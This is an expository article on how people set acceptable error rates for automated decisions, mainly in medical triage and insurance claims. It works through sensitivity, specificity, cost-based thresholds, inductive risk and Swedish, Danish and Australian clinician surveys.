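# Accuracy thresholds people require before trusting automated decisions

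## Error rates, trust and the two kinds of component

An accuracy threshold is the highest error rate (or lowest accuracy) at which a person or institution will accept an automated system's decisions. Automated systems compute tax bills, read electrocardiograms and steer cars, and someone has to decide how often each may be wrong. People rarely decide this only by asking whether the machine errs less than a human would. Their decision also depends on how serious a mistake would be, their experience with the system, and whether anyone can understand its failures.

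Medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, raises most of these difficulties at once. A system might ask people with chest pain about their symptoms and then send them either to hospital or home. It can send home somebody who is having a heart attack, which clinicians call under-triage, or send somebody with a strained muscle to hospital, which they call over-triage.

### Counting the mistakes

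The error rate is the share of a system's decisions that are wrong, and accuracy is the share that are right. Neither figure distinguishes missed heart attacks from needless trips to hospital, but sensitivity and specificity do. Sensitivity is the share of emergencies that the system sends to hospital, and specificity is the share of patients without an emergency that it sends home. The base rate is the share of all patients who have an emergency.

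Suppose 1,000 patients use the system, 50 of them have a true emergency, and the system has 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity.

| | True emergency | No emergency | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sent to hospital | 47.5 | 475 | 522.5 |
| Sent home | 2.5 | 475 | 477.5 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

(The half patients are averages; in a group of 2,000 the system would catch 95 emergencies and miss 5.)

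The system is right about 47.5 + 475 = 522.5 patients, so its accuracy is about 52%, barely better than a coin toss. Yet it misses only two or three emergencies in a thousand patients. Nearly all of its mistakes are needless referrals. The general formula explains why:

accuracy = sensitivity × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate)

With a base rate of 5%, specificity counts nineteen times as much as sensitivity toward overall accuracy. A system that sent every patient home would be 95% accurate and miss all 50 emergencies. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Rasmus Arvidsson, a general practitioner and researcher, points out that an AI will never miss a serious disease if it calls everyone sick. Such an AI would have 100% sensitivity but only 5% accuracy on these 1,000 patients.

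Real systems produce figures much like those in the table. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots 112 written psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency. Average accuracy was only 53%, but the chatbots recognised 94% of the emergencies, and 763 of their 786 wrong answers overstated the urgency. In *The Triage Capability of Laypersons*, 91 participants judged whether fictitious patients needed emergency care. They were right 82% of the time but caught only 67.5% of the emergencies. Ranking the two groups by accuracy alone would favour the laypeople, even though they missed a larger share of the emergencies.

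A developer can usually trade sensitivity against specificity. Many systems compute a risk score and refer every patient who scores above a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more emergencies but also sends more healthy people to hospital. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that their chatbots ranked cases by urgency in much the same order and differed mainly in where they set the cut-offs between levels. When the researchers adjusted the cut-offs for each chatbot, accuracy rose without the chatbots catching fewer emergencies, at least on reworded versions of the same cases. A poor accuracy figure may therefore reflect the choice of cut-off more than an inability to tell sick people from healthy ones.

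The base rate varies widely between settings. *Chest Pain is Common but Actual Severity is Rare* (Fernandez, 2016) reports that 5.5% of adult visits to US emergency departments for non-traumatic chest pain led to a serious diagnosis, so 50 in 1,000 is realistic there. *Diagnoses and mortality in EMS-callers suffering chest pain* (Pedersen, Bøtker and colleagues, 2016) reports confirmed acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a threatened one) in 11% of Danes who called the emergency number with chest pain. *Prevalence, Clinical Characteristics, and Angiographic Patterns Associated with Acute Coronary Syndrome* reports a figure of 65.7% at the chest pain unit of a cardiac institute in Dar es Salaam. If the triage system moved from the first setting to the last with the same sensitivity and specificity, its accuracy would rise from about 52% to about 80%, and the share of its referrals that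 are true emergencies would rise from 9% to 78%.

In practice, sensitivity and specificity also depend on which cases the testers choose and what information they supply, so an error rate means very little without its set of cases. The chatbots in the psychiatric study under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues contrast this with a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, which under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies in a set of 60 medical cases with a nearly identical urgency scale. On the same 60 cases, another tool, OpenEvidence, under-triaged a quarter of the emergencies when given only symptoms and none when also given objective clinical data.

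A tool's error rate also depends on what counts as a mistake. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, review a Finnish symptom checker whose advice researchers compared with a nurse's for 877 patients. The tool matched the nurse exactly in 53.7% of cases and under-triaged 17.2%. The researchers rated it "safe" in 97.6%, because they counted over-cautious advice and some mildly under-cautious advice as safe. A press release could accurately lead with any of these three figures.

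### Trust and reliance

Trust is the attitude that a system will do what a person depends on it to do. Reliance is acting on the system's output, with or without trust. A patient who doubts a triage system may still follow its advice to stay at home because they cannot reach a doctor. That patient relies on the system without trusting it. A nurse may trust the system but still examine every patient because the hospital's rules require it.

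Research does not always distinguish trust from reliance. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, cites the common definition of trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects well of the other party. It then uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under uncertainty and limited control, because behaviour is what experiments can observe. This is a sensible choice for an economist, but a finding about "trust" may then be a finding about what people did. Irlenbusch also warns that using a system does not necessarily show confidence in it, since people hand personal data to automated systems out of inattention or competitive pressure as well as conviction.

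Just over seven in ten of the Swedish physicians in the University of Gothenburg's account had tried chat-based AI tools, but few used them for clinical decisions, and few of the people surveyed reported high trust. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of about 40 million people a day using ChatGPT Health within weeks of its launch, when there was little independent evidence about its safety. That figure doesn't show how many users trusted the advice or followed it.

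More trust or reliance is not good in itself. In Irlenbusch's survey, reliance is well calibrated when people follow a system where it improves their decisions and hold back where it is unreliable. A nurse who overrules the triage system's correct referral relies on it too little, and a patient who follows its bad advice and goes home despite worsening pain relies on it too much.

### Four thresholds

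"The accuracy people require" can refer to four quantities, which may differ even for one system and one group of patients.

The stated threshold is what people say they would accept when asked. The 95% and 50% in the table are the levels that Swedish physicians required of a chest-pain AI in a survey reported in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026). The main weakness of such answers is that respondents face no consequences for giving them.

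The revealed threshold is the one that people's behaviour implies. DAIC (2015), a cardiology trade publication, reported on chest-pain patients whose emergency evaluation had found nothing wrong. About one in 1,817 of them went on to have a life-threatening event, and doctors routinely admitted such patients anyway. If doctors were only weighing harms, this practice would imply that they considered one missed event at least as bad as some 1,800 needless admissions. But they were probably also influenced by national guidelines, which recommended admission, and by a strong fear of missing a heart attack. Weinstock, a physician quoted there, had discussed the choice with patients and found only one who wanted to stay. It can therefore be hard to tell whose threshold the behaviour reveals.

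A third figure, the calculated threshold, is based on the harm of a missed emergency, the harm of a false alarm and the base rate, which together determine which error rates would leave patients better off on balance. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, 2026) projects that AI-assisted triage might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 emergency visits. That is between one and ten extra false alarms for each avoided miss, depending on how the ranges are paired. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the relative harms, and a hospital with no free beds may reach a different answer from one with plenty. The projection also relies on assumed base rates and cut-offs, so it is more an illustration of the trade-off than a measurement of it.

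The regulatory threshold is the performance a regulator demands before a system may go on sale or stay in use. Developers must meet it whatever patients or economists think. Triage in primary care barely has such a threshold. Alamoudi and colleagues say the field has no agreed evidence thresholds, and *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes that developers largely set the performance targets themselves.

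Evidence about one of these thresholds is often weak evidence about another. For example, someone can say in a survey that an AI must never miss a heart attack, then follow an app's advice that same evening to wait until morning before seeking care.

### Deterministic and probabilistic components

Most automated systems combine two kinds of component. A deterministic component always gives the same output for the same input and state, where "state" means whatever the component has stored. For example, if a tax is 20% of income above 10,000, the formula gives a bill of 6,000 on an income of 40,000 every time, until someone changes the stored rate.

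A probabilistic component outputs a statistical estimate or a random draw, so some errors are to be expected even when it works as designed. An image classifier, for example, might return a probability of 0.8 that a photographed mole is cancerous. If its probabilities are accurate, about two in ten moles with that score are harmless, so a doctor who removes all of them will remove some unnecessarily, even though nothing in the system has broken. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested models that similarly assign a probability to each urgency category. The best model triaged 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases correctly. Allowed a 5% margin of error, it could decide for or against an emergency from a few early answers for about half of users, leaving the other half for a longer assessment.

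The two labels can apply to the same part. An image classifier's output is an estimate, but if nobody changes the classifier's internal numbers, it may return exactly 0.8 for the same photograph every time. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at a temperature of zero, a hosted model does not always repeat itself exactly. Weilnhammer and colleagues had a language model sort the same recommendations three times at that setting, and its agreement with itself was 0.988 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

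Engineers and the public tend to find deterministic components reassuring, and how reliable each kind of component can be is partly a matter of measurement. But two inferences from the word "deterministic" are mistaken.

A deterministic component can give the same wrong answer every time, as a tax formula does when its rate is too high. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, compared two triage tools, one in which a language model judged the urgency and one in which a fixed statistical model did. They ran 40 cases through each tool 20 times. The fixed model gave the same urgency level on every run, whereas the language model gave its most common answer in 85% of runs on average. But on 10,030 hospital cases, the fixed model matched the recorded urgency 43% of the time, against 57% for the language model, and it under-triaged 30% of patients, against 13%. Determinism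 does not appear to have caused the gap. The tools differed in several other ways, and the fixed model treated any symptom missing from the notes as absent. The nurses who recorded the urgency levels had also seen the patients' vital signs, which neither tool had. Still, a hospital that chose between the two on consistency would have chosen the one that under-triaged more patients. Hand-written rules can also be consistently wrong. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, the rule-based symptom checker of England's NHS 111 service directed a case of acute glaucoma, an eye emergency, to a nurse's phone call instead of the emergency department.

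A deterministic component can also be hard to understand. A neural network is a very long calculation, and its millions or billions of internal numbers come from training on examples, not from a programmer. If those numbers are fixed, nothing is drawn at random and the arithmetic runs in the same order, the network will turn the same chest-pain history into the same decision each time. An engineer could write down every multiplication and still be unable to say why a patient was sent home. The international standards body ISO (2020), in its guide to testing AI-based systems, treats complexity and non-determinism as separate problems for the tester.

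A system can remain opaque even when it gives an explanation in plain words. Mount Sinai researchers found that ChatGPT Health often named the dangerous signs in its explanation but still reassured the patient. In one asthma case, it identified early warning signs of respiratory failure but advised waiting.

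## How the costs of mistakes determine an acceptable error rate

Anyone who can estimate what mistakes cost can calculate an acceptable error rate. Suppose an insurer's staff decide 4% of claims wrongly, each wrong decision costs the insurer 1,000, and staff time costs 20 per claim. The insurer then spends an average of 0.04 × 1,000 + 20 = 60 per claim. An automated system that costs 1 per claim to run would be no more expensive as long as its mistakes cost at most 59 per claim on average. If each of its mistakes also costs 1,000, its acceptable error rate is 59 ÷ 1,000 = 5.9%.

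### The break-even rule

In general, automation saves money when

machine error rate × loss per machine error + machine running cost < human error rate × loss per human error + human running cost

Solving for the machine's error rate gives

machine error rate < (human error rate × loss per human error + human running cost − machine running cost) ÷ loss per machine error

The insurer can accept a system that makes almost 50% more mistakes than its staff, because the saving in staff time pays for the extra mistakes. But a machine's mistakes may cost more than a person's. A clerk might notice a slip the same afternoon, while a wrong automated payment might go unnoticed until a customer complains months later. If late discovery raises the loss per machine error to 1,475, the system has to be as accurate as the staff. At 1,500, the acceptable error rate falls to 3.9%, slightly below the staff's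 own.

The size of the loss from a mistake also matters, even when both kinds of error cost the same. If a mistake costs 100, the insurer can accept a machine error rate of up to 23%. If it costs 100,000, the limit is 4.02%, because the 19 saved on each claim is trivial beside the losses. So when mistakes are very expensive, the savings from using a machine justify almost no extra errors.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) uses a similar calculation to choose between large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. It puts a price on each error, each second of delay and each refusal to answer. On difficult mathematics questions, the more expensive "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, were better value once a mistake cost more than one cent. When waiting was also priced at $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10 per mistake.

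Estimating the loss is the hard part. For a wrong medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson multiply a typical malpractice payout of $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, about 1 in 1,500 by their figures. That comes to $333, although they also describe the estimate as about $1,000. Both figures measure only the cost to whoever pays the claim. A patient with an undiagnosed cancer loses far more, and the estimate leaves out the harm to patients who never sue. If the insurer in the example used 333 instead of 1,000, its acceptable machine error rate would rise to 9.7%. A calculated threshold can therefore look generous simply because whoever calculates it doesn't bear most of the harm.

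### When to act on a single case

The break-even rule covers a long run of decisions, but a system also needs to know when one particular case is suspicious enough to act on. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the standard answer for medicine. Treating a patient who has the disease brings some benefit, B, and treating a patient who doesn't have it does some harm, H. If the probability of disease is p, treatment gains p × B on average and costs (1 − p) × H. The gain is larger when

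p > H ÷ (H + B)

Suppose that sending a heart-attack patient to hospital does 19 times as much good as a needless trip does harm. Then the threshold is 1 ÷ (19 + 1), or 5%, and anyone whose chance of having a heart attack is higher than that should go.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing first. This gives two thresholds. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the test-treatment threshold the doctor should treat without testing. If the test itself does a harm T, the thresholds are

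testing threshold = ((1 − specificity) × H + T) ÷ ((1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B)

test-treatment threshold = (specificity × H − T) ÷ (specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B)

The chest-pain system from the previous section, with 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity, can serve as the test. If the ratio is still 19 to 1 and using the system does a tenth as much harm as a needless trip, through delay and worry, the two thresholds are about 3% and 28%. A group in which 5% have an emergency falls between them, so the system is worth using. At the Dar es Salaam unit, where nearly two thirds of patients had a heart attack or a threatened one, it would be better to treat everyone as an emergency than to use this system to send some of them home, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places.

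### Misses against false alarms

The same reasoning applies to the cut-off for an automated classifier. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the best cut-off as the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a miss and a false alarm. When the two cost the same, the system should flag cases with a probability above 50%. When a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, it should flag everything above 10%, and most of its flags may well be false alarms.

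Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, work through an example with published costs for lead poisoning. Wrongly diagnosing a healthy person cost $105 more than correctly clearing them, while missing a poisoned person cost $1,798 more than correctly diagnosing and treating them. These figures put the cut-off for diagnosing poisoning at a probability of 105 ÷ (105 + 1,798), or 5.5%. The cost of a miss counts only what a correct diagnosis would have saved, so missing an untreatable disease may cost little, however severe the disease is.

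The base rate matters as well. For tuberculosis, Kaivanto and Steel use an estimate that a miss costs 400 times as much as a false alarm, which means flagging anyone with more than about a 0.25% chance of having the disease. They then calculate the cut-off that the same hypothetical, fairly weak test should have in each of three populations.

| Population | Prevalence | Share of cases the test should catch | Share of healthy people it should flag |
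| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.05% | 14% | 1.6% |
| Romania | 0.12% | 40% | 10% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia | 0.87% | 96% | 78% |

In Lusaka, an average person is already above the 0.25% threshold before taking the test, so the test should clear them only if it gives good evidence that they are healthy. In the United States, a result has to raise the odds of disease fivefold before flagging someone is worthwhile. The calculation assumes that a cost ratio taken from American physicians also holds in Romania and Zambia, which is doubtful, and a better test would narrow the differences between countries. Even so, requiring 90% sensitivity everywhere would suit Lusaka but send large numbers of healthy people to American clinics.

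### The cost of checking

The break-even rule also has to include the cost of checking a system's decisions. If the insurer's staff audit one automated claim in ten at a cost of 20 each, the audits add 2 to the average cost of a claim and lower the acceptable error rate from 5.9% to 5.7%. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) counts such audits as human work, along with the cases the system hands to staff.

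Checking pays best when staff concentrate on the doubtful cases. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, shows that human review is worthwhile only if the machine's accuracy is below

1 − reviewer's error rate − (cost of review ÷ loss per error)

For the insurer this is 1 − 0.04 − 0.02, or 94%. A claim on which the system has more than a 6% chance of being wrong should go to a person. (The limit is 6% and not 5.9% because the insurer has already spent 1 on running the system.)

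That calculation assumes that reviewers are as accurate on the doubtful claims as on the rest. They may not be, since a claim that is hard for the machine could easily be hard for a person too. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) points out that handing over a group of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the machine on that group. A reviewer's overall error rate is therefore not enough to predict whether handing over those cases will help.

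Reviewers also spend time on checks that don't lead to a correction. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system that flags possible errors in payments under SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. In its main scenario, 80% of flags point to real errors, and staff correct 80% of those. So staff correct an error in 64 of every 100 reviews, and each corrected error costs about one and a half times as much as a single review.

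### When an aid is worse than no aid

The calculations so far also assume that people use a machine's output sensibly. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon examined how people performed with imperfect diagnostic aids, such as alarms and detection systems. They concluded that an aid that was right less than about 70% of the time was more likely to harm performance than improve it.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how Wickens and Dixon arrived at this figure. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, of people working with and without an aid. They scored each comparison by whether the aid made a statistically significant difference, for better or worse, and fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed from harm to benefit at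 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise with stricter rules for including studies, and measured the size of each effect instead of just its statistical significance. The 34 comparisons in 12 studies gave a similar crossover, 65%, but the confidence interval now ran from 39% to 72%. The evidence for harm was weak because only two of the 12 studies had found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from one research group and had people do several tasks at once in simulated flying or drone operation. Without those two studies, the researchers could not have calculated a crossover.

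The individual results also vary too much for one figure to cover them. In one of the 12 studies, an aid that was right 67% of the time helped people greatly in a simple visual search. In a flight simulation, a 60%-reliable aid that caught every event but raised many false alarms did serious harm. An equally reliable aid that raised no false alarms but missed most events had mixed effects. I would treat 70% as a warning that poor aids can do harm, not as a standard for buying one.

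Whether a system passes the 65% mark can depend on which correct decisions are counted. The air traffic system that prompted the report warns controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close. It passed when Rein and colleagues gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it correctly ignored, and fell short when they gave it no credit for those pairs.

A bad aid can do harm because people don't always ignore it. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people depend less on an aid as it gets worse, but they may keep using it even when they would do better without it. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people also cross-checked an aid more often when it performed worse. Cross-checking protects them from some of its mistakes but takes time away from their other work.

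In all these experiments, a person works with an aid. An aid that is right 75% of the time might help a baggage screener who looks at every bag anyway, but still be too inaccurate to replace the screener.

### Reasons to ask more of a machine

Many people want a machine to make fewer mistakes than the person it replaces, even where the break-even rule would allow it to make more. Some of their reasons are sound, and most of the sound ones concern losses that a simple average leaves out.

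One reason to be stricter with a machine is that it can repeat a single fault across thousands of decisions. If the insurer's clerks make independent mistakes on 4% of 10,000 claims, the total will fall between about 360 and 440 some 95% of the time. Suppose a system is normally perfect but has a 4% chance of a fault that spoils all 10,000 claims. It also makes 400 mistakes on average, so the break-even rule treats it as equal to the clerks. But it exposes the insurer to a 4% chance of losing 10 million at once, which might bankrupt it. However, an engineer who finds the fault can correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with a hundred clerks. How much stricter the insurer should be depends on how quickly it would notice a fault. It can limit the damage by using the system on a small share of claims at first.

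When one automated system checks another, it catches fewer mistakes if the two tend to err on the same cases. Two systems that each err 5% of the time would both be wrong on only 0.25% of cases if their errors were independent. If the second system fails on 60% of the cases that the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 3%. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) reports that the errors of small and large language models are correlated, and uses this correlation to let a small model decline questions that a larger one would probably also get wrong. Across six benchmarks, this cut costs by 13% and errors by 5% on average, with about 4% more refusals.

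Unclear liability is another reason for caution. A patient knows whom to pursue when a doctor misreads a scan, but when software misreads it, the hospital, the supplier and the doctor who accepted the result may all blame each other. If the patient ends up without compensation, the hospital leaves that loss out of its calculation and sets too lenient a threshold. A stricter threshold is a crude correction for this, and the case for it weakens once a law or contract settles who pays.

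A machine may also shift harm onto different people. Suppose the insurer's clerks make mistakes on 4% of claims from every group of customers. A machine makes mistakes on 2% of claims from 900 customers and 12% of claims from the other 100, perhaps because their documents are in another language. Total mistakes fall from 40 to 30, but mistakes in the smaller group triple. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, describes a similar division in the regulation of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Overstating their danger imposes needless costs on industry, while understating it harms public health. Adding up the losses doesn't settle whether one group should be harmed for another's benefit.

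However, turning down a better system also causes losses. Suppose a machine errs on 3% of claims, its mistakes cost the same as the staff's, and the insurer handles a million claims a year. If the insurer holds out for an error rate of 1%, each year of waiting leads to 10,000 extra wrong decisions, which cost 10 million, and adds 19 million in running costs. The argument that lives are lost by waiting for safer self-driving cars rests on the same arithmetic. These losses are easy to overlook because they come from mistakes people were already making.

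The insurer should also avoid counting the same reason twice. If it has raised its estimate of the loss per machine error to 1,500 because it finds such errors late, the 3.9% limit already accounts for the delay. Halving the limit again to be safe needs another reason, such as the risk of a single ruinous fault.

### Whether any threshold can be purely factual

Even when people agree on the losses, someone must decide whether the evidence shows that a system meets its threshold. Suppose the insurer tests a machine on 1,000 claims and finds 30 errors, a rate of 3%. A machine with a true error rate of 3.9%, the insurer's limit, would do that well or better about one time in 13. The insurer must judge whether that risk is small enough, because the test result doesn't determine it.

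This is an instance of what philosophers call the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the chance of drawing a wrong conclusion from incomplete evidence. Rudner (1953) gave the classic version in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept one. Rudner argued that how strong it must be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Scientists therefore make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses, and not only when they choose what to study.

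Conventional standards of evidence also imply a judgment about the costs of mistakes. Researchers in many fields accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. Kaivanto and Steel calculate that, for a fairly discriminating test of a hypothesis that is as likely to be true as false, 5% is the best choice only if wrongly accepting the hypothesis is about 3.6 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. Most researchers who use the 5% standard have presumably never considered that ratio.

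*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) argues that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Its example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child should demand more certainty that the batch is safe than a vet about to inoculate a monkey, so no single verdict can suit both. Even the strictest standard would be wrong for the vet. If scientists report a probability, the doctor and the vet can each weigh the consequences separately.

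Rudner had anticipated this argument. He said that to report a probability of 0.98 is to accept the hypothesis that it is 0.98, which raises the same problem again. Jeffrey replied that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also conceded that his account bears little resemblance to ordinary science, in which textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

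Douglas replies more practically that researchers make choices with foreseeable consequences long before they have a probability to report. She describes a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave dioxin to rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. On the last occasion, in 1990, seven experts working at the paper industry's request settled disagreements by majority vote, and the state of Maine later relaxed its regulation of dioxin. Dioxin looks safer or more dangerous depending on whether pathologists call borderline growths harmless or cancerous. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally reduce this problem, but at the higher doses the liver damage made those rats identifiable.

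Automated systems depend on many such choices. People have to label the borderline scans that a classifier learns from, and testers measure its error rate against the same kind of labels. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, adds that developers must decide how heavily to penalise each kind of error during training, which requires judging how those errors would affect people. Keeping the penalties equal is also a judgment, and would be a poor one for a disease like lead poisoning.

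Jeffrey's division of labour is still useful. MacGillivray (2019) argues that value judgments belong in an explicit analysis of the decision, and that risk assessors should not introduce them informally into the assessment. A developer could partly follow this advice by publishing a triage system's sensitivity and specificity at several cut-offs, together with the rules for labelling borderline cases. Each hospital could then choose the cut-off that suited its own costs. It would still rely on the developer's labels, but it could see how they were made. Jeffrey never claimed that such choices would be free of values. He and Rudner disagreed about whether scientists should weigh the consequences of a mistake, but neither doubted that somebody must do so before acting.

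## Error rates that doctors, patients and workers say they would accept

In 2025, Arvidsson and colleagues asked people in Sweden directly how many mistakes they would allow medical AI to make. They mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the general population. About 225 physicians (45%) and 155 members of the public (31%) replied. Earlier studies of opinion on medical AI often relied on volunteers from online panels, and the researchers knew of none that had asked a nationally representative random sample for the minimum performance it would accept.

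### A nurse who catches 84 emergencies in 100

The questionnaire described three tasks: triaging chest pain, triaging sore throats, and detecting heart attacks on an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). For each, it stated how well humans currently do, then asked for the largest number of cases an AI should be allowed to miss or refer needlessly.

In the chest-pain case, a nurse sent 84 of 100 emergencies to hospital, and 66 of 100 patients who didn't need to go. Physicians required an AI to catch 95 of 100 emergencies, and the public required all 100. Both groups wanted needless referrals cut to 50 of 100. The last two columns below apply these rates to the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 50 of them with an emergency.

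| | Caught, per 100 emergencies | Referred needlessly, per 100 others | Missed, per 1,000 patients | Referred needlessly, per 1,000 patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse | 84 | 66 | 8 | 627 |
| AI, as physicians require | 95 | 50 | 2.5 | 475 |
| AI, as the public requires | 100 | 50 | 0 | 475 |

Both groups also demanded more of an AI than of humans for sore throats and ECGs. The public's figure of 100 is presumably a median, since the mean would be 100 only if every respondent accepted no misses. If so, at least half of them accepted none. The University of Gothenburg notes that the response rate is in line with similar studies but leaves some uncertainty about how well the answers represent the population.

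### Why a system can't catch everything and still be useful

To catch every emergency, a triage system needs a cut-off below the lowest score any emergency receives. Some heart attacks look much like a strained muscle on the evidence available at the time. A cut-off low enough to include them also flags every healthy patient who looks at least as suspicious. The more patients the system assesses, the more likely it is that one will have an even less typical heart attack, which would require a still lower cut-off.

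*External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm* shows how few patients an algorithm may clear when it is set to miss very few heart attacks. Researchers applied a cautious cut-off to the ECGs of 5,031 patients, aiming to clear only those who were very unlikely to be having a heart attack. The algorithm cleared 706 patients (14%), 23 of whom were having one. Its sensitivity was 97.6%, still below what the Swedish public wanted. These figures imply a specificity of only about 17%, so about 83 of every 100 patients without a heart attack were not cleared. All 23 missed heart attacks were of a type that lacks the most recognisable ECG pattern.

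More information about the patient can improve this trade-off. When the researchers combined the ECG algorithm with a blood test for heart muscle damage, they could clear 33% of the same patients.

The physicians' requirement of 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity looks more attainable. *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction*, which pools earlier studies, reports an average sensitivity of 89.4% and specificity of 96%. Because that specificity is well above what the physicians require, a developer could probably lower the cut-off and catch more heart attacks. But results varied widely between the studies, and reading an ECG is a different task from judging a patient's symptoms. Arvidsson and colleagues say their respondents' thresholds exceed the performance of many existing systems, though they see signs that newer research is narrowing the gap.

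A requirement that the AI beat humans on both missed cases and false alarms may be harder to meet. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* compares AI-assisted readings with physicians' own for STEMI, the type of heart attack that shows the recognisable pattern. Sensitivity was 96.7% with the AI and 68.3% without it, but specificity was 75.9% with the AI and 84.5% without it. There were few such heart attacks, so the sensitivities are rough.

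*Current landscape and research gaps in artificial intelligence for ophthalmic nursing* describes a triage tool for eye emergencies with 94.5% sensitivity and 42.4% specificity, compared with 96.4% and 25.1% for nurses on the same cases. The review doesn't count this as an overall advantage for the tool, because it describes sensitivity as the most important measure in emergency triage. If 50 of 1,000 patients had a true emergency, the tool would miss about one more than the nurses did and raise 164 fewer false alarms. It would be the better choice unless a miss was more than about 170 times as bad as a false alarm. If 300 of the 1,000 had an emergency, that ratio would fall to about 21. Anyone who required the tool to beat nurses on both measures would reject it at either emergency rate.

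### Specialists on their own work

The Swedish physicians answered questions about AI in general practice and emergency care, whatever their own field, while respondents to three other surveys answered questions about AI in their own specialty.

*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes what led a hospital radiology department in Copenhagen to ask that question. The department had spent almost a year preparing to use an algorithm that diagnoses osteoarthritis from knee X-rays. A local expert thought the algorithm misclassified the first patient, and the team realised it had never decided how many mistakes would be too many.

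In an informal smartphone app poll at a morning conference in February 2022, 44 staff members said what error rate they would accept in assessing knee osteoarthritis, both from radiologists and reporting radiographers and from AI models. On average, they accepted 11.3% for the humans and 6.8% for the AI. Respondents included secretaries and administrative staff as well as people who read X-rays. Everyone answered the question about humans first.

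The researchers also excluded a 45th respondent as an outlier. This person, who may have misread the question, would have accepted a 30% error rate from humans and 80% from AI. Including this answer narrows the gap from 4.5 points to about 3.3, and a rough reconstruction from the published figures suggests that the gap would then fall just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The poll is better evidence that some staff hold AI to a stricter standard than of how much stricter that standard is.

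The same algorithm had an error rate of 13% in an earlier validation, and human readers had error rates of 10% to 14% when researchers compared them with experts. So the staff would accept roughly the current error rate from humans, but would accept only about half the current rate of either from the AI. Such a low rate may not be measurable. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that experts disagree about the same knee X-rays. If two experts disagree about 10% of X-rays, an algorithm that always agreed with one of them would have a 10% error rate when judged by the other.

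In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025) asked Australian dermatologists and trainees how an AI's errors should compare with those of dermatologists, rather than what percentage of errors would be acceptable. They asked about AI that supports a dermatologist's diagnosis and AI that non-specialist health workers use to screen for melanoma. They received 122 completed surveys, a response rate of 16.2%.

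| Level of error the AI should reach | Supporting a dermatologist's diagnosis | Melanoma screening by non-specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better than the best dermatologist | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| Equal to the best | 30.3% | 23.0% |
| Better than the average | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| Equal to the average | 18.9% | 24.6% |
| Equal to the worst | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| No answer | 6.6% | 6.6% |

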